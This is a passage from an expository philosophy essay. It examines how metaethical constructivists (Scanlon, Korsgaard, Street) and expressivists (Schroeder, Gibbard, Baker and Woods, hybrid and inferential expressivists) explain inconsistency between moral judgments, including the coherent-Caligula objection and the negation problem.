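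Consistency contributes little to these results. "Anyone may break a promise to a shorter person" is consistent and treats like cases alike, but short people could reasonably reject it. The result depends mostly on what counts as reasonable. Joseph Raz objects that such tests give results only if we already assume moral views that need independent support. Scanlon partly agrees, because he thinks reasoning about reasons has to start from some judgments about reasons, so no procedure could produce all of them. Raz's objection would be more damaging to someone who hoped to derive morality from consistency alone.

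### Korsgaard's argument from valuing

Korsgaard comes closer to having that hope. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by relying on some description under which they value themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Camille values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover.
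3. These roles give Camille reasons only if she endorses them on reflection, so their authority depends on her capacity to reflect and choose.
4. In valuing anything, she is therefore committed to valuing that capacity, which Korsgaard calls "humanity".
5. Reflective endorsement requires principles that hold for everyone, so she must value humanity in other people too.

If the argument works, anyone who values anything must value everyone's humanity "on pain of incoherence". A Mafioso's views on loyalty and revenge might fit together perfectly, but he would still be inconsistent, because those views conflict with the value of everyone's humanity, which he accepts by valuing anything.

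Critics of step 4 object that a condition of something's value need not itself be valuable. A medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, but illness isn't valuable. Korsgaard replies that some principles are constitutive of an activity, just as being a habitable shelter is part of being a house. On her view, someone who doesn't follow these principles isn't fully an agent. This would answer the objection if valuing humanity were part of acting for reasons, but the critics doubt that it is.

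### A smoker's mistake

Street thinks that valuing as such doesn't commit people to anything so substantial. In a 2008 paper, she proposed that something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. The judgment withstands scrutiny if it follows from those other judgments and the non-moral facts. An outsider can work out what follows without approving of it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, retells Street's example of a woman whose project seems an appalling waste of her talents. Given the project, it would still be good for her to buy a calculator.

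*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains the account with two simple organisms that Street imagines. One values only survival and the other only its own death. The first has a reason not to eat a poisonous plant and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know about the poison. Neither value is correct or incorrect, because neither organism has another value to test it against.

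Because a person has many values, some of those values can be mistaken. Street's example is Alex, who enjoys smoking but also values his health. Suppose Alex judges that the pleasure is worth the risk. He could be wrong about the facts, for example if he believes that his brand is harmless. He could also be wrong by the standards of his other values. If he thinks he has strong reasons to complete certain projects in his seventies, and he needs good health to do so, he is giving his health too little weight. We can call him mistaken without appealing to a standard he rejects. The relevant standpoint is that of the person whose reasons are in question, so if Dora cares about keeping her word and Karl doesn't, the judge could be right that only Dora had a decisive reason to get up.

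Greif asks what happens if Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. He may still be underestimating the value of his health, or he may now value it less, in which case he is no longer making a mistake. Greif argues that Street has no way to tell these possibilities apart. That seems too pessimistic. If Alex is still saving for a voyage he plans to make at 72, and keeps hiding his cigarettes from himself, he probably hasn't given up the values that count against smoking. But some cases will be unclear, and Alex could sometimes escape the charge of inconsistency just by caring less about his health.

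Resolving an inconsistency the wrong way can also change which judgments are correct. Suppose Alex wrongly concludes that his later projects don't matter, and then stops caring about them. He may no longer have a decisive reason to give up smoking. Greif finds it harder to take reasons seriously if they can depend on past mistakes like this.

Regret raises a similar difficulty. Greif imagines that Alex once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. If he had the relevant facts right at the time, and none of his values then counted decisively against joining, Street's account implies that he had no decisive reason to stay out. A defender could say that his regret expresses his current values, but the regret seems to be about what he did then.

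### When neither value is deeper

Alex's conflict has a solution because some of his values are deeper than others. Street thinks that scrutiny should start from a person's most strongly held values, because these are most truly the person's own. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (Levy 2019) discusses Street's example of someone who judges that they have conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, and the person is allergic to them. The judgment about a long life takes priority because it supports many of the person's other judgments and draws support from them.

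Greif doubts that Street is entitled to this priority rule. Street wants the rules of scrutiny to be part of what valuing is, so that she needn't rely on independent truths about how people ought to reason. But someone who starts from a weaker value and infers that their health doesn't matter still seems to be valuing, though badly. The rule also doesn't settle how to weigh one strong value against several weaker ones. Greif gives the example of a closeted lesbian whose orientation conflicts with her religion, her moral views and her fear of rejection. Street accepts that without a correct order in which to consider a person's values, there would be no fact about what reasons the person has.

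The rule doesn't resolve every conflict. In Levy's example, someone judges that they ought to have lunch, to choose the soup over the salad, and to choose the salad over the soup. Neither preference is deeper. On Street's account, someone who knowingly accepts two directly conflicting judgments hasn't really made either of them, so neither gives rise to a reason. Levy concludes that the person has no reason to order either the soup or the salad, even though they can see that both are nice and filling.

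Street could say that anyone who ought to do something has some reason to take any *sufficient* means to it. Levy objects that killing oneself is a sufficient means of ending one's hunger, and most people judge that they have no reason to do that. But Street already accepts a principle about *necessary* means. Having either the soup or the salad is necessary for having lunch at this café, so the person has a reason to have one or the other. Levy mentions this but doesn't think it solves the problem. The principle does make the result less strange, since the person would still be wrong to skip lunch. Opponents of moral dilemmas say much the same about Dora's promises to Ana and Ben. It is still odd, though, that the taste of the soup is no reason to order it.

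The same result is harder to accept when the values are deep. Suppose Alex's closest friendships revolve around smoking and matter to him exactly as much as his plans for old age. A realist can say that there is a right answer about whether he should stop, but that he can't see it because his values conflict. On Street's view, that conflict may mean there is no right answer for him to see.

### Coherence theories of moral truth

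Street's account resembles a coherence theory of truth, on which a claim is true if and only if it coheres with a specified set of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that coherence here must mean more than consistency, because two claims that contradict each other can each be consistent with the same set. For example, "zoos are wrong" and "zoos are not wrong" are each consistent with the judge's verdicts on promises. More plausible versions of the theory require the set to entail the claim, or the claims to support one another.

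Dorsey (2006), in *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*, develops a coherence theory of moral truth, starting from Quine's view that a coherence theory is the "lot of ethics". Ryan (2000), in *Coherentist Naturalism in Ethics*, proposes that what is right is whatever corresponds to the largest and most coherent set of a society's moral values. Ryan thinks nobody would know how to interpret the claim that something right might be repugnant to all our shared values. But a lone reformer might believe this, and the claim would seem intelligible, even if reformers usually appeal to at least one value their society already holds.

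Bertrand Russell objected to coherence theories on the grounds that false claims also cohere with some set of claims. For example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits a suitably invented biography. Coherence theorists reply that only sets of claims people actually believe count, and nobody believes that biography. This reply helps less in ethics, because people do hold opposing sets of values.

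Constructivists add something to coherence. Rawls adds impartiality, Scanlon adds reasonable rejection, and Korsgaard adds a commitment to humanity that she thinks every agent already has. Street adds the least, but her account still differs from a coherence theory. If a coherence theory counts a claim as true whenever the agent's set of values entails it, then the survival-loving organism's only value is trivially true, because every claim entails itself. Street says that this value is neither correct nor incorrect. In her view, a person's reasons also depend on the values they actually have, even if another set of values is more coherent.

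### The ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, introduced the best-known objection to accounts like Street's. It concerns an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is right about all the non-moral facts, and none of his other values count against torture. The accounts imply different answers to whether he is making a mistake:

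| Account | Is Caligula mistaken? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Torture for fun is wrong whatever he values |
| Scanlon | Yes | His victims could reasonably reject any principle that allows it |
| Korsgaard | Yes | His values conflict with a commitment to humanity |
| Street | No | Torture follows from his values and the facts |
| Ryan | Yes, in most societies | Torture conflicts with the society's most coherent set of values |

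Street accepts that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people. She tries to make such results less shocking by looking closely at what these characters would be like. One is an anorexic who values a trim figure above her life, knows all the relevant facts and has no deeper value that counts against starving herself. Levy quotes Street as saying that, after long talks with this woman, we might tell her, "Go for it."

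That is easier to say to someone who is harming only herself, but Street doesn't have to say it to Caligula. His victims have reasons of their own to stop him, and so does anyone else who cares about them. However, Street can't say that he has overlooked a reason not to torture them.

Filling in the details of a case can reveal a hidden conflict. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Philosophy, et cetera's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's observation that if the man starts to care at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. Caligula need not have such a conflict. Street also can't dismiss him as unrealistic, because she thinks a theory of value has to handle hypothetical cases.

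Street also denies that moral commitments lose their force because people might have had different ones. Love is contingent in the same way, and it is still compelling. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move people is different from its authority over them. Even if Street is right, the comparison only explains why other people can go on opposing torture wholeheartedly, and it gives Caligula no reason to stop.

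Korsgaard would deny that a Caligula like this is possible. He values something, so by step 4 he must value his own humanity, and by step 5 his victims' humanity as well. He could resist step 5 by saying that his capacity to choose matters to him because it is his, and that his victims may say the same about theirs. Everyone would then follow the same principle without having to value anyone else. Korsgaard argues in her lectures that reasons can't be private in this way. If she is right, Caligula has misunderstood what reasons are, but showing this requires a disputed theory of reasons.

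Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, starts from the need for people to reason with others. She argues that no group can coherently adopt a principle of undermining its own members' agency, which rules out coercing and deceiving them. But Caligula wants to act on his principle himself, without proposing that everyone adopt it.

Others keep more of Street's approach but widen the standpoint beyond the individual's. James Lenman requires people to deliberate together as a community. Julia Driver appeals to general rules that arise from the practical perspective of social creatures. Dale Dorsey, in later work, appeals to a shared human nature and calls the immoralist socially self-defeating rather than incoherent. All three can criticise Caligula, but only on grounds that he can reject without contradicting himself.

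Realists use the case as an argument against Street:

1. If Street's account is correct, the coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people.
2. He does not have most reason to torture people.
3. So Street's account is not correct.

Street rejects line 2, but many realists are more confident of it than of any argument for constructivism. They still have to explain how they know it, and Street's evolutionary argument challenges this sort of confidence. A more ordinary case raises the same problem for her account. Suppose someone could save a drowning child without risk or sacrifice, but nothing they value gives them a reason to do it. Street's account seems to imply that they have no reason to save the child. This person is easier to imagine than the coherent Caligula, and the conclusion is nearly as hard to accept as it is in his case.

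These cases count heavily against the view that a judgment is correct whenever it fits a person's own values. They leave open whether a judgment must fit the right standpoint to be correct, and Scanlon can agree with realists about both Caligula and the child.

### Whether the norm of coherence is itself constructed

If judgments are correct because they survive a procedure, one can ask why the procedure requires consistency. Russ Shafer-Landau presents constructivists with a dilemma. If nothing constrains the procedure, its results are arbitrary. If something does, the constraint looks like the kind of standard realists believe in, one that no procedure produced.

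Street answers that the basic rules are part of what it is to judge. Someone who claims to judge that they have conclusive reason to be home by midnight, but knowingly denies having any reason to catch the last train that would get them there, isn't really making a normative judgment, just as someone without children isn't a parent. Neither is someone who says at the same time that there is a reason to do something and that there is no reason to do it.

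Ordinary inconsistency is still possible. The judge who condemned Dora and excused Karl can sincerely hold both verdicts, because they conflict only given two further premises that the judge may not have thought about. But once the judge accepts those premises and sees the conflict, it is hard to say what the judge thinks about Karl.

Street's answer works less well for more detailed rules. Bratman points out that it isn't clear how to state even the rule about means and ends. The rule might apply to any reason or only to conclusive ones, and Street's own versions of it differ slightly. If the concept of judging fixed the rule, one would expect it to be easier to state.

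Hussain considers a bolder answer, "constructivism all the way down". On this view, even the claim that a procedure would have a certain outcome is true because the procedure would support that claim, and so on without end. Hussain doesn't think this regress is obviously vicious, but argues that the view faces a version of Russell's objection to coherence theories. For example, "whatever Caligula approves of is correct" passes its own test if Caligula approves of it. It is hard to tell whether the objection is fatal.

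Perhaps some circularity is unavoidable. O'Neill argues that any defence of the most basic standards of reasoning either uses those standards, and so is circular, or fails to defend them as basic. This works well as a defence of the rule against contradiction, because even an opponent of the rule relies on it when claiming that its supporters are wrong. But it works poorly for the requirements to start from one's deepest values or to value everyone's humanity, because people can reject these without contradicting themselves. The rule against contradiction therefore has the best claim to be part of judging, but it also rules out the least.

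### Two consistent repairs

Even this minimal norm matters more to constructivists than to realists. If correctness depends on what follows from a standpoint, a contradiction within the standpoint makes every judgment correct, because in ordinary logic contradictory premises entail any conclusion. For example, if a standpoint includes the verdict that Karl did wrong, it follows that either Karl did wrong or all zoos should close. If the standpoint also includes the verdict that Karl did not do wrong, it follows that all zoos should close. Any other judgment could be derived the same way, so constructivists have to discount at least one of the two verdicts before any judgment can be correct and its opposite incorrect.

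Consistency still doesn't determine which verdict to discount. Scanlon's test favours condemning both Dora and Karl. On Street's account, the answer depends on what Dora and Karl care about. If both care more about being people their friends can count on than about a morning in bed, both had decisive reason to get up.

Suppose the judge tosses a coin to choose between the repairs. For a realist, there is an even chance that both verdicts will end up wrong. Street could say the same in most cases, since people's values usually favour one side. There might be no correct answer only if Dora and Karl were each torn between friendship and sleep, with neither value deeper than the other.

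## Expressivism and the negation problem

Realists and constructivists can say that "Karl did wrong" and "Karl did not do wrong" are inconsistent because they cannot both be correct. Expressivists want to say this too, but they must first explain the inconsistency through the attitudes the sentences express, because on their account the sentences are not fundamentally reports about Karl. It has proved hard to find two attitudes that conflict in the right way.

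### The Frege-Geach problem

The difficulty is part of a wider one, the *Frege-Geach problem*. In the 1960s Peter Geach, building on a point of Gottlob Frege's, challenged expressivists to explain arguments like this:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid. But suppose "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from being used to express disapproval of lying. Someone who asserts line 2 need not disapprove of lying, since they are only saying what would follow if it were wrong. The words "lying is wrong" then seem to mean one thing in line 1 and another in line 2. If so, the argument is invalid for the same reason as this one from Woods's *The Frege Geach Problem* (2017): Barclays is a bank, banks are the shores of bodies of water, so Barclays is the shore of a body of water.

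Hare replied that "lying is wrong" could express disapproval on its own and contribute to some other state of mind as part of a longer sentence, without changing its meaning. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but nobody concludes that "green" changes its meaning when "not" comes before it. Expressivists then need rules for working out which state of mind a complex sentence expresses from the states its parts express, and those rules have to make Geach's argument valid.

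Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, recommends starting with the simplest inconsistency, which is between a sentence and its negation. An argument is valid only if its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion, so expressivists need to explain inconsistency before they can explain validity.

Expressivists model their account of inconsistency on belief. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" express beliefs that nobody can consistently hold together, and perhaps this is what makes the sentences inconsistent. Someone who intends to be in Leeds at noon and also intends not to be there makes much the same mistake as someone with contradictory beliefs. Schroeder calls belief and intention *inconsistency-transmitting*, meaning that it is inconsistent to hold the attitude towards inconsistent contents. Wondering is different,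 because people can consistently wonder whether it will rain and also wonder whether it won't. If disapproval is like belief in this respect, expressivists seem able to explain why moral judgments can be inconsistent with each other.

### A missing place for "not"

Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that they don't. There are three places to put "not" in "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong", but only two in "Jon disapproves of murdering":

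| Jon's view | The same view in terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of murdering |
| Jon does **not** think that murdering is wrong | Jon does **not** disapprove of murdering |
| Jon thinks that murdering is **not** wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that **not** murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of **not** murdering |

The second row is true of Jon even if he has never thought about murder. In the third row he thinks murder is permissible, and in the fourth he thinks it is obligatory. An account is useful only if it distinguishes all three. The third row, which has no translation, is the one that contradicts "murdering is wrong".

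Perhaps "not wrong" expresses disapproval of something else that nobody has thought of yet. Schroeder has a short proof that it can't. It is easier to follow with a harmless example:

1. Suppose "whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of something, x. To explain why it is inconsistent with "whistling is wrong", x has to be inconsistent with whistling.
2. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of something, y, that is inconsistent with not whistling.
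3. Anyone who does x is not whistling, and anyone who does y is whistling. So x and y are inconsistent with each other.
4. It follows that disapproving of x conflicts with disapproving of y, which makes "whistling is not wrong" inconsistent with "not whistling is not wrong".
5. But those two sentences are consistent. Most people accept both, because they think whistling is optional.

"Whistling is not wrong" also cannot express a settled refusal to disapprove of whistling. Sinclair (2011) explains in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation* that this reading would fail to distinguish someone who thinks whistling is fine from an agnostic, who thinks nobody could have sufficient reason to judge the matter either way.

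### A second attitude

The natural response is to add a second attitude. "Murdering is not wrong" would express *tolerance* of murdering, and it would be inconsistent to tolerate what one disapproves of. Simon Blackburn proposed something similar in 1988, and Schroeder thinks that every expressivist account before his own relied on such a move.

Schroeder objects that this assumes the conflict it was supposed to explain. He imagines a woman who believes in two separate, unanalysable properties, permissibility and impermissibility. She adds that it is logically impossible for anything to have both, and that by "not permissible" she means "impermissible". The right sentences are then inconsistent, but only because she has stipulated it, and the meaning of "not" plays no part in her explanation.

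Schroeder distinguishes two kinds of conflict. *A-type inconsistency* comes from holding one attitude towards inconsistent contents, such as believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't. *B-type inconsistency* here covers any other conflict, such as disapproving of murdering and tolerating it, though Schroeder limits the term to conflicts between two different attitudes towards the same content. He thinks expressivists may rely on A-type inconsistency, since belief and intention are clear examples of it, but that good examples of B-type are rare.

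The problem also arises for words other than "not", such as "and". Jon might think that drinking is wrong and driving is wrong, or he might think only that drinking and driving is wrong. He might also think that each is wrong without ever putting the two thoughts together. "Disapproves" again has too few places to mark all these differences, so expressivists seem to need another new attitude for "and". Negating the result requires a further one, and so on without end. Expressivists would then have to assume infinitely many unexplained conflicts instead of one.

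### Commitments, plans and norms

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted this consequence in 2006. They start with a basic moral attitude, "ought-commitment", and hold that each way of building a more complex sentence produces a new kind of commitment, which they define by its inferential role. Adding "not", for example, produces the commitment that is inconsistent with the original. Schroeder replies that this only describes the attitude expressivists need and, however complex the description, doesn't show that anyone has it.

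In 2009 Horgan and Timmons tried to say more about that attitude. "Unpleasant" means more than "not pleasant", since many things are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Similarly, they argue, being *unopposed* to stealing is more than not opposing it. Jon opposes stealing if, among other things, he is disposed to refrain from taking sweets from children because taking them is stealing. He is unopposed if he is disposed not to refrain for that reason (he might still refrain because taking them makes the children cry). If he has never thought about stealing, he has neither disposition.

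This identifies a separate state that nobody can be in while opposing stealing. But Mabrito (2018), in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*, objects that two states can exclude each other without being inconsistent as contradictory beliefs are. Suppose Marie is disposed to get headaches around paint and Angela is disposed not to. Nobody can have both dispositions, but Marie and Angela don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons have to show that opposing stealing and being unopposed to it are more like contradictory beliefs than like these dispositions.

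Gibbard's 2003 account uses imaginary planners who have decided what to do in every possible situation. The set of planners who think murdering is wrong represents the state of mind that "murdering is wrong" expresses, and the set of all other planners represents the state that "murdering is not wrong" expresses. The account also gives simple rules for "and" and "or". Schroeder objects, as he does to Horgan and Timmons, that when Gibbard assigns the remaining planners to the negated sentence, he stipulates that it expresses a conflicting state without saying what that state is.

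Gibbard's planners are also never neutral. Each has decided either to whistle or not to whistle, so those who reject "whistling is not the thing to do" have all decided that whistling is, which makes whistling obligatory whenever it is permitted. In 2006, James Dreier proposed letting planners be indifferent, meaning they have decided that it doesn't matter whether they whistle. This restores the difference between permitted and obligatory. But someone who thinks whistling is wrong must also disagree with the indifferent planners, and that disagreement is again B-type. Dreier himself worries that expressivists may first have to explain how indifference differs from indecision.

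Gibbard's earlier idea, that moral judgments express the acceptance of norms, may do better. A complete norm sorts acts into required, forbidden and merely permitted. Pérez Carballo, in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, uses this to give an A-type explanation. "Cannibalism is wrong" expresses acceptance of a set of norms that all forbid cannibalism, while "cannibalism is not wrong" expresses acceptance of a set that all permit it. Both sentences express the same attitude, acceptance, and its two contents are incompatible because no norm belongs to both sets.

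Critics can ask why it is inconsistent to accept incompatible norms. Pérez Carballo answers that anyone who explains inconsistency in terms of belief faces the same question. A person can consistently think rain somewhat likely and dry weather somewhat likely, so incompatible contents alone don't explain why contradictory beliefs are inconsistent. This reply is fair, but it shows only that expressivists are no worse off than their opponents, since it gives neither side an explanation.

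Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, attribute the problem to the moral words instead. They find the same pattern in nonmoral sentences. If loving tennis means liking everything about it, then Sally can fail to love tennis, like tennis but not in every way, or like everything about *not* playing tennis. On their view, "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" contain a similar hidden "all", which provides the missing place for "not". But Mabrito's question about headaches arises here too. If Sally likes everything about tennis and Tom doesn't, it isn't obvious that this difference is a disagreement.

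### Being for

Schroeder models his own solution on belief. Believing that grass is green has two parts, the attitude of believing and the property of being green, and "not" can go between them. If "grass is green" instead expressed an unanalysable attitude towards grass, *believing-green*, there would be no place for the "not" in "grass is not green". Believing-not-green would have to be a second attitude, and its conflict with the first would be unexplained.

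Disapproval should therefore have two parts as well. Schroeder calls the general attitude *being for*. It is a positive attitude towards doing something, and people who are for something tend to do it, other things being equal. To disapprove of murdering is to be for *blaming for* murdering. That makes room for all three negations:

| Jon's view | In terms of being for |
|---|---|
| Murdering is wrong | Jon is for blaming for murdering |
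| He does not think that murdering is wrong | Jon is **not** for blaming for murdering |
| Murdering is not wrong | Jon is for **not** blaming for murdering |
| Not murdering is wrong | Jon is for blaming for **not** murdering |

Disapproval is now understood as being for blaming, and tolerance as being for not blaming. They conflict because nobody can both blame and not blame someone for the same thing. What looked like a B-type conflict, with different attitudes toward the same content, is therefore really A-type, with the same attitude toward inconsistent contents. This explanation assumes only that being for inconsistent things is itself inconsistent, as intending inconsistent things is.

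"And" and "or" work the same way, which is enough to deal with Geach's argument. Let L be blaming for lying and B be blaming for getting one's little brother to lie. The first premise expresses being for L. The second amounts to "either lying is not wrong or getting your little brother to lie is wrong", and expresses being for (not L, or B). Someone who denies the conclusion is for not B. Nobody can do all three things that a person with these attitudes is for, so accepting the premises and denying the conclusion is inconsistent.

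The judge who condemned Dora and excused Karl makes a similar mistake. If the judge also accepts that either both acted wrongly or neither did, the judge is for blaming Dora, for not blaming Karl, and for blaming both or neither.

Schroeder says that "blaming for" is only an example and that "avoiding" would do as well, but the choice seems to matter more than he suggests. If avoiding an act is just not doing it, then not avoiding whistling is whistling, and avoiding *not* whistling is also whistling. The last two rows of the table become the same, which was the problem with Gibbard's planners.

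The choice between "blaming" and "avoiding" also affects moral dilemmas. A judge can consistently be for blaming Dora if she helps Ana and for blaming her if she doesn't, since it is possible to do both. With "avoiding" in place of "blaming", the judge would be inconsistent. Philosophers still debate whether expressivists should leave room for dilemmas, and Ryo Tanaka published a paper on the question in 2024.

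Baker's *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* (2017) raises a related difficulty about the most general evaluative terms, such as "makes sense". Gibbard analyses "wrong" in terms of anger at the person who did the act, so he too has a third place for "not" there. He has no third place with the general terms, because there is no second attitude such as anger to put between the plan and the act. Baker argues that if Schroeder extends the attitude of being for to cover these terms, either there are disagreements and valid inferences that people can't put into words, or expressivists lose their simple explanation of how moral judgments guide action, which was a main reason to accept expressivism.

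### The cost to ordinary belief

The largest cost appears when moral and non-moral words occur in the same sentence. Mabrito's review of *Being For*, the 2008 book in which Schroeder develops the theory, illustrates this with three sentences:

- Stealing is not wrong.
- The sky is not blue.
- Stealing is wrong or the sky is blue.

The three sentences are jointly inconsistent. If all inconsistency is A-type, they must all express the same attitude, and the first expresses being for. So the belief that the sky is not blue must also be a kind of being for. Schroeder suggests that to believe something is to be for *proceeding as if* it is true, that is, for treating it as settled when deciding what to do.

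This is an odd result for expressivists. Many of them start from a sharp contrast between beliefs, which represent the world, and attitudes, which move people to act, but the theory now treats beliefs as attitudes of that kind.

It also creates a new problem with "not". The rule that worked for "wrong" implies that "the sky is not blue" expresses being for *not* proceeding as if the sky is blue. But that fits someone who has no idea what colour the sky is. Someone who believes that the sky isn't blue is for proceeding as if it is *not* blue. Non-moral sentences now have one more place for "not" than they need, whereas the original problem was that moral sentences had one too few.

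Schroeder repairs the theory by letting every sentence express a pair of attitudes, a stronger and a weaker one. For moral sentences the two have to be identical, or the original problem returns. Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, point out that this creates a problem for Schroeder's suggestion that "might" replaces the stronger attitude with the weaker. If the two are identical, "murdering might be wrong" expresses exactly what "murdering is wrong" does. Schroeder accepts that something in the theory must change. He isn't an expressivist, and thinks expressivism looks less plausible the more one learns about its commitments.

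### Ordinary conflicts between attitudes

Expressivists could avoid all this if they were allowed B-type conflicts after all. Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, argue that they are. They call conflicting attitudes *discordant*, to keep this fault separate from inconsistency between sentences, and they think discordance is often B-type:

- *Preferences.* Someone prefers pizza to soup, soup to salad, and salad to pizza. No two of the things preferred need be inconsistent in a way that explains the fault.
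- *Degrees of confidence.* Someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't. A sensible person with 60% and 40% has attitudes towards exactly the same contents.
- *Intention with belief.* Someone intends to spend Saturday with Ana and intends to spend it with Ben, while believing that they can't do both. The intentions are discordant only because of the belief.
- *Liking and disliking.* Someone likes a pair of shoes, all things considered, and also dislikes them, all things considered. Shoes don't have negations, so inconsistent contents can't be the trouble.

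Baker and Woods add that disapproving of both dancing and not dancing is merely mean-spirited, while both approving and disapproving of dancing is discordant. If so, disapproval doesn't even transmit inconsistency, and its most obvious conflicts are B-type, between different attitudes toward the same thing.

They also deny that A-type conflict is better understood than B-type conflict. Calling belief "inconsistency-transmitting" identifies a feature that belief has and fear lacks, since people can fear both that a prisoner has escaped and that he hasn't, but it doesn't explain the difference. Whatever does explain it, perhaps the function of belief, may well explain B-type conflict too.

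These examples seem to show that B-type conflict isn't rare, but they don't show that disapproval and tolerance conflict in this way, or explain what tolerance is. They also raise an objection that Mark van Roojen made in 1996, that discordance is too common to explain logical inconsistency. Someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining" seems to express discordant attitudes, yet the sentence isn't a contradiction, because both halves could be true.

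Baker and Woods answer that logic applies to sentences, not attitudes. Two sentences are *logically* inconsistent if their logical words and structure alone are enough to show that they express discordant attitudes. Anyone who understands "not" can see that "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" conflict, but seeing what is odd about the remark on the rain requires understanding "believe", which isn't a logical word. Realists need a similar distinction. "This is water" and "this is not H₂O" can't both be true, but the conflict isn't a logical one, since recognizing it takes some knowledge of chemistry.

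If expressivists explain truth by way of discordance, they still have to explain how both halves of the remark about the rain could be true. Their test is whether someone else could agree with the remark without discordance. If Frank says "It is raining and I don't believe that it is", Lou can reply "That's true" without discordance, because Lou is only saying that it is raining and that Frank doesn't believe it. Nobody can agree with "murder is wrong and murder is not wrong" without discordance.

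Baker and Woods don't offer a full set of rules for complex sentences, and they accept that such rules must not rely on infinitely many unexplained conflicts. Mabrito's review sketches how such rules might work. Attitudes have aims, as belief aims at truth, and they are inconsistent when their aims can't all be achieved. "Stealing is wrong" might express an attitude toward stealing with the aim of bringing about blame for it, and "stealing is not wrong" an attitude toward stealing with the aim of *not* achieving that first aim. This at least gives an account of what tolerance is. It would still need to explain why incompatible aims amount to inconsistency, since two chess players have incompatible aims and need not disagree about anything.

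### Inconsistent sentences and conflicting states of mind

All these proposals assume that sentences are inconsistent because the states of mind they express conflict. The remark about the rain shows that states can conflict when the sentences are consistent. Sentences can also be inconsistent when the states don't conflict, as when someone who knows no chemistry accepts both "this is water" and "this is not H₂O" without being confused. Conflict between attitudes therefore explains, at best, only the inconsistencies that people can recognise just by understanding the words.

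Even when both kinds of conflict occur together, one may not explain the other. *Hybrid expressivists* such as Michael Ridge hold that a moral judgment combines an attitude with an ordinary belief. Suppose Connie disapproves of whatever fails to maximise happiness. Her judgment that lying is wrong consists of that disapproval and the belief that lying fails to maximise happiness. To judge that lying is not wrong, she would keep the disapproval but believe that lying does maximise happiness. Anyone who made both judgments would have contradictory beliefs, so hybrid expressivism seems to solve the negation problem.

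Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, argue that it doesn't. Hybrid expressivists don't think that Connie's verdict is true if and only if her belief about happiness is true. If lying does maximise happiness but is wrong because it breaks a moral rule, her belief is false and her verdict is true. So even if two such beliefs can't both be true, it doesn't follow that the two verdicts can't both be true. Hybrid expressivists have shown that a person who accepts both sentences must be inconsistent somewhere, but not why the sentences themselves are inconsistent.

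### The sidestep

Bex-Priestley and Gamester propose asking instead what people are doing when they think that two moral sentences are inconsistent. Expressivists usually explain what it is to *think* an act wrong, rather than what it is for the act to be wrong, and they could treat inconsistency the same way.

To think that two sentences are inconsistent is to think that they can't both be true. Someone who thinks this of "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" thinks that lying can't be both wrong and not wrong. On one expressivist theory of "can't", this thought combines approval of certain qualities in an adviser with the belief that no adviser with those qualities would think lying both wrong and not wrong. Most people want their advisers to have at least consistent beliefs about ordinary facts. According to hybrid expressivists, anyone who thinks lying both wrong and not wrong has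 contradictory beliefs about ordinary facts. So people who want consistent advisers are committed to thinking that the two sentences are inconsistent.

The argument relies on an expressivist theory of possibility, which critics may reject. It also moves from "we are committed to believing this" to "this is so". Bex-Priestley and Gamester admit that this step isn't logically valid, though they think it is less worrying for non-realists. Finally, the argument gives a reason to *accept* that the sentences are inconsistent without explaining why they are. Bex-Priestley and Gamester say that there is no further explanation to give at this level. Schroeder asked for one, so he would probably not be satisfied.

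### Assent and dissent

Incurvati and Schlöder start from how people answer questions. Someone who asks "Is murdering wrong?" and answers "Yes!" expresses assent, and someone who answers "No!" expresses dissent. Assenting to and dissenting from the same thing is inconsistent. They take this B-type conflict as basic, but it is the only one their account of "not" needs, and anyone can observe it in conversation.

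They then explain words by what one may infer from using them, an approach they call *inferential expressivism*. Two of the rules are:

- From assent to "not A", infer dissent from A.
- From assent to "x is wrong", infer disapproval of x, and the other way round.

On this account, "wrong" is an ordinary predicate, so it can be negated like any other. Using it commits people to disapproval, but the word doesn't itself express disapproval. Someone who says that murdering is not wrong assents to a negated claim, and is thereby committed to dissenting from "murdering is wrong". "Grass is not green" works the same way, so sentences that mix moral and non-moral words cause no special trouble.

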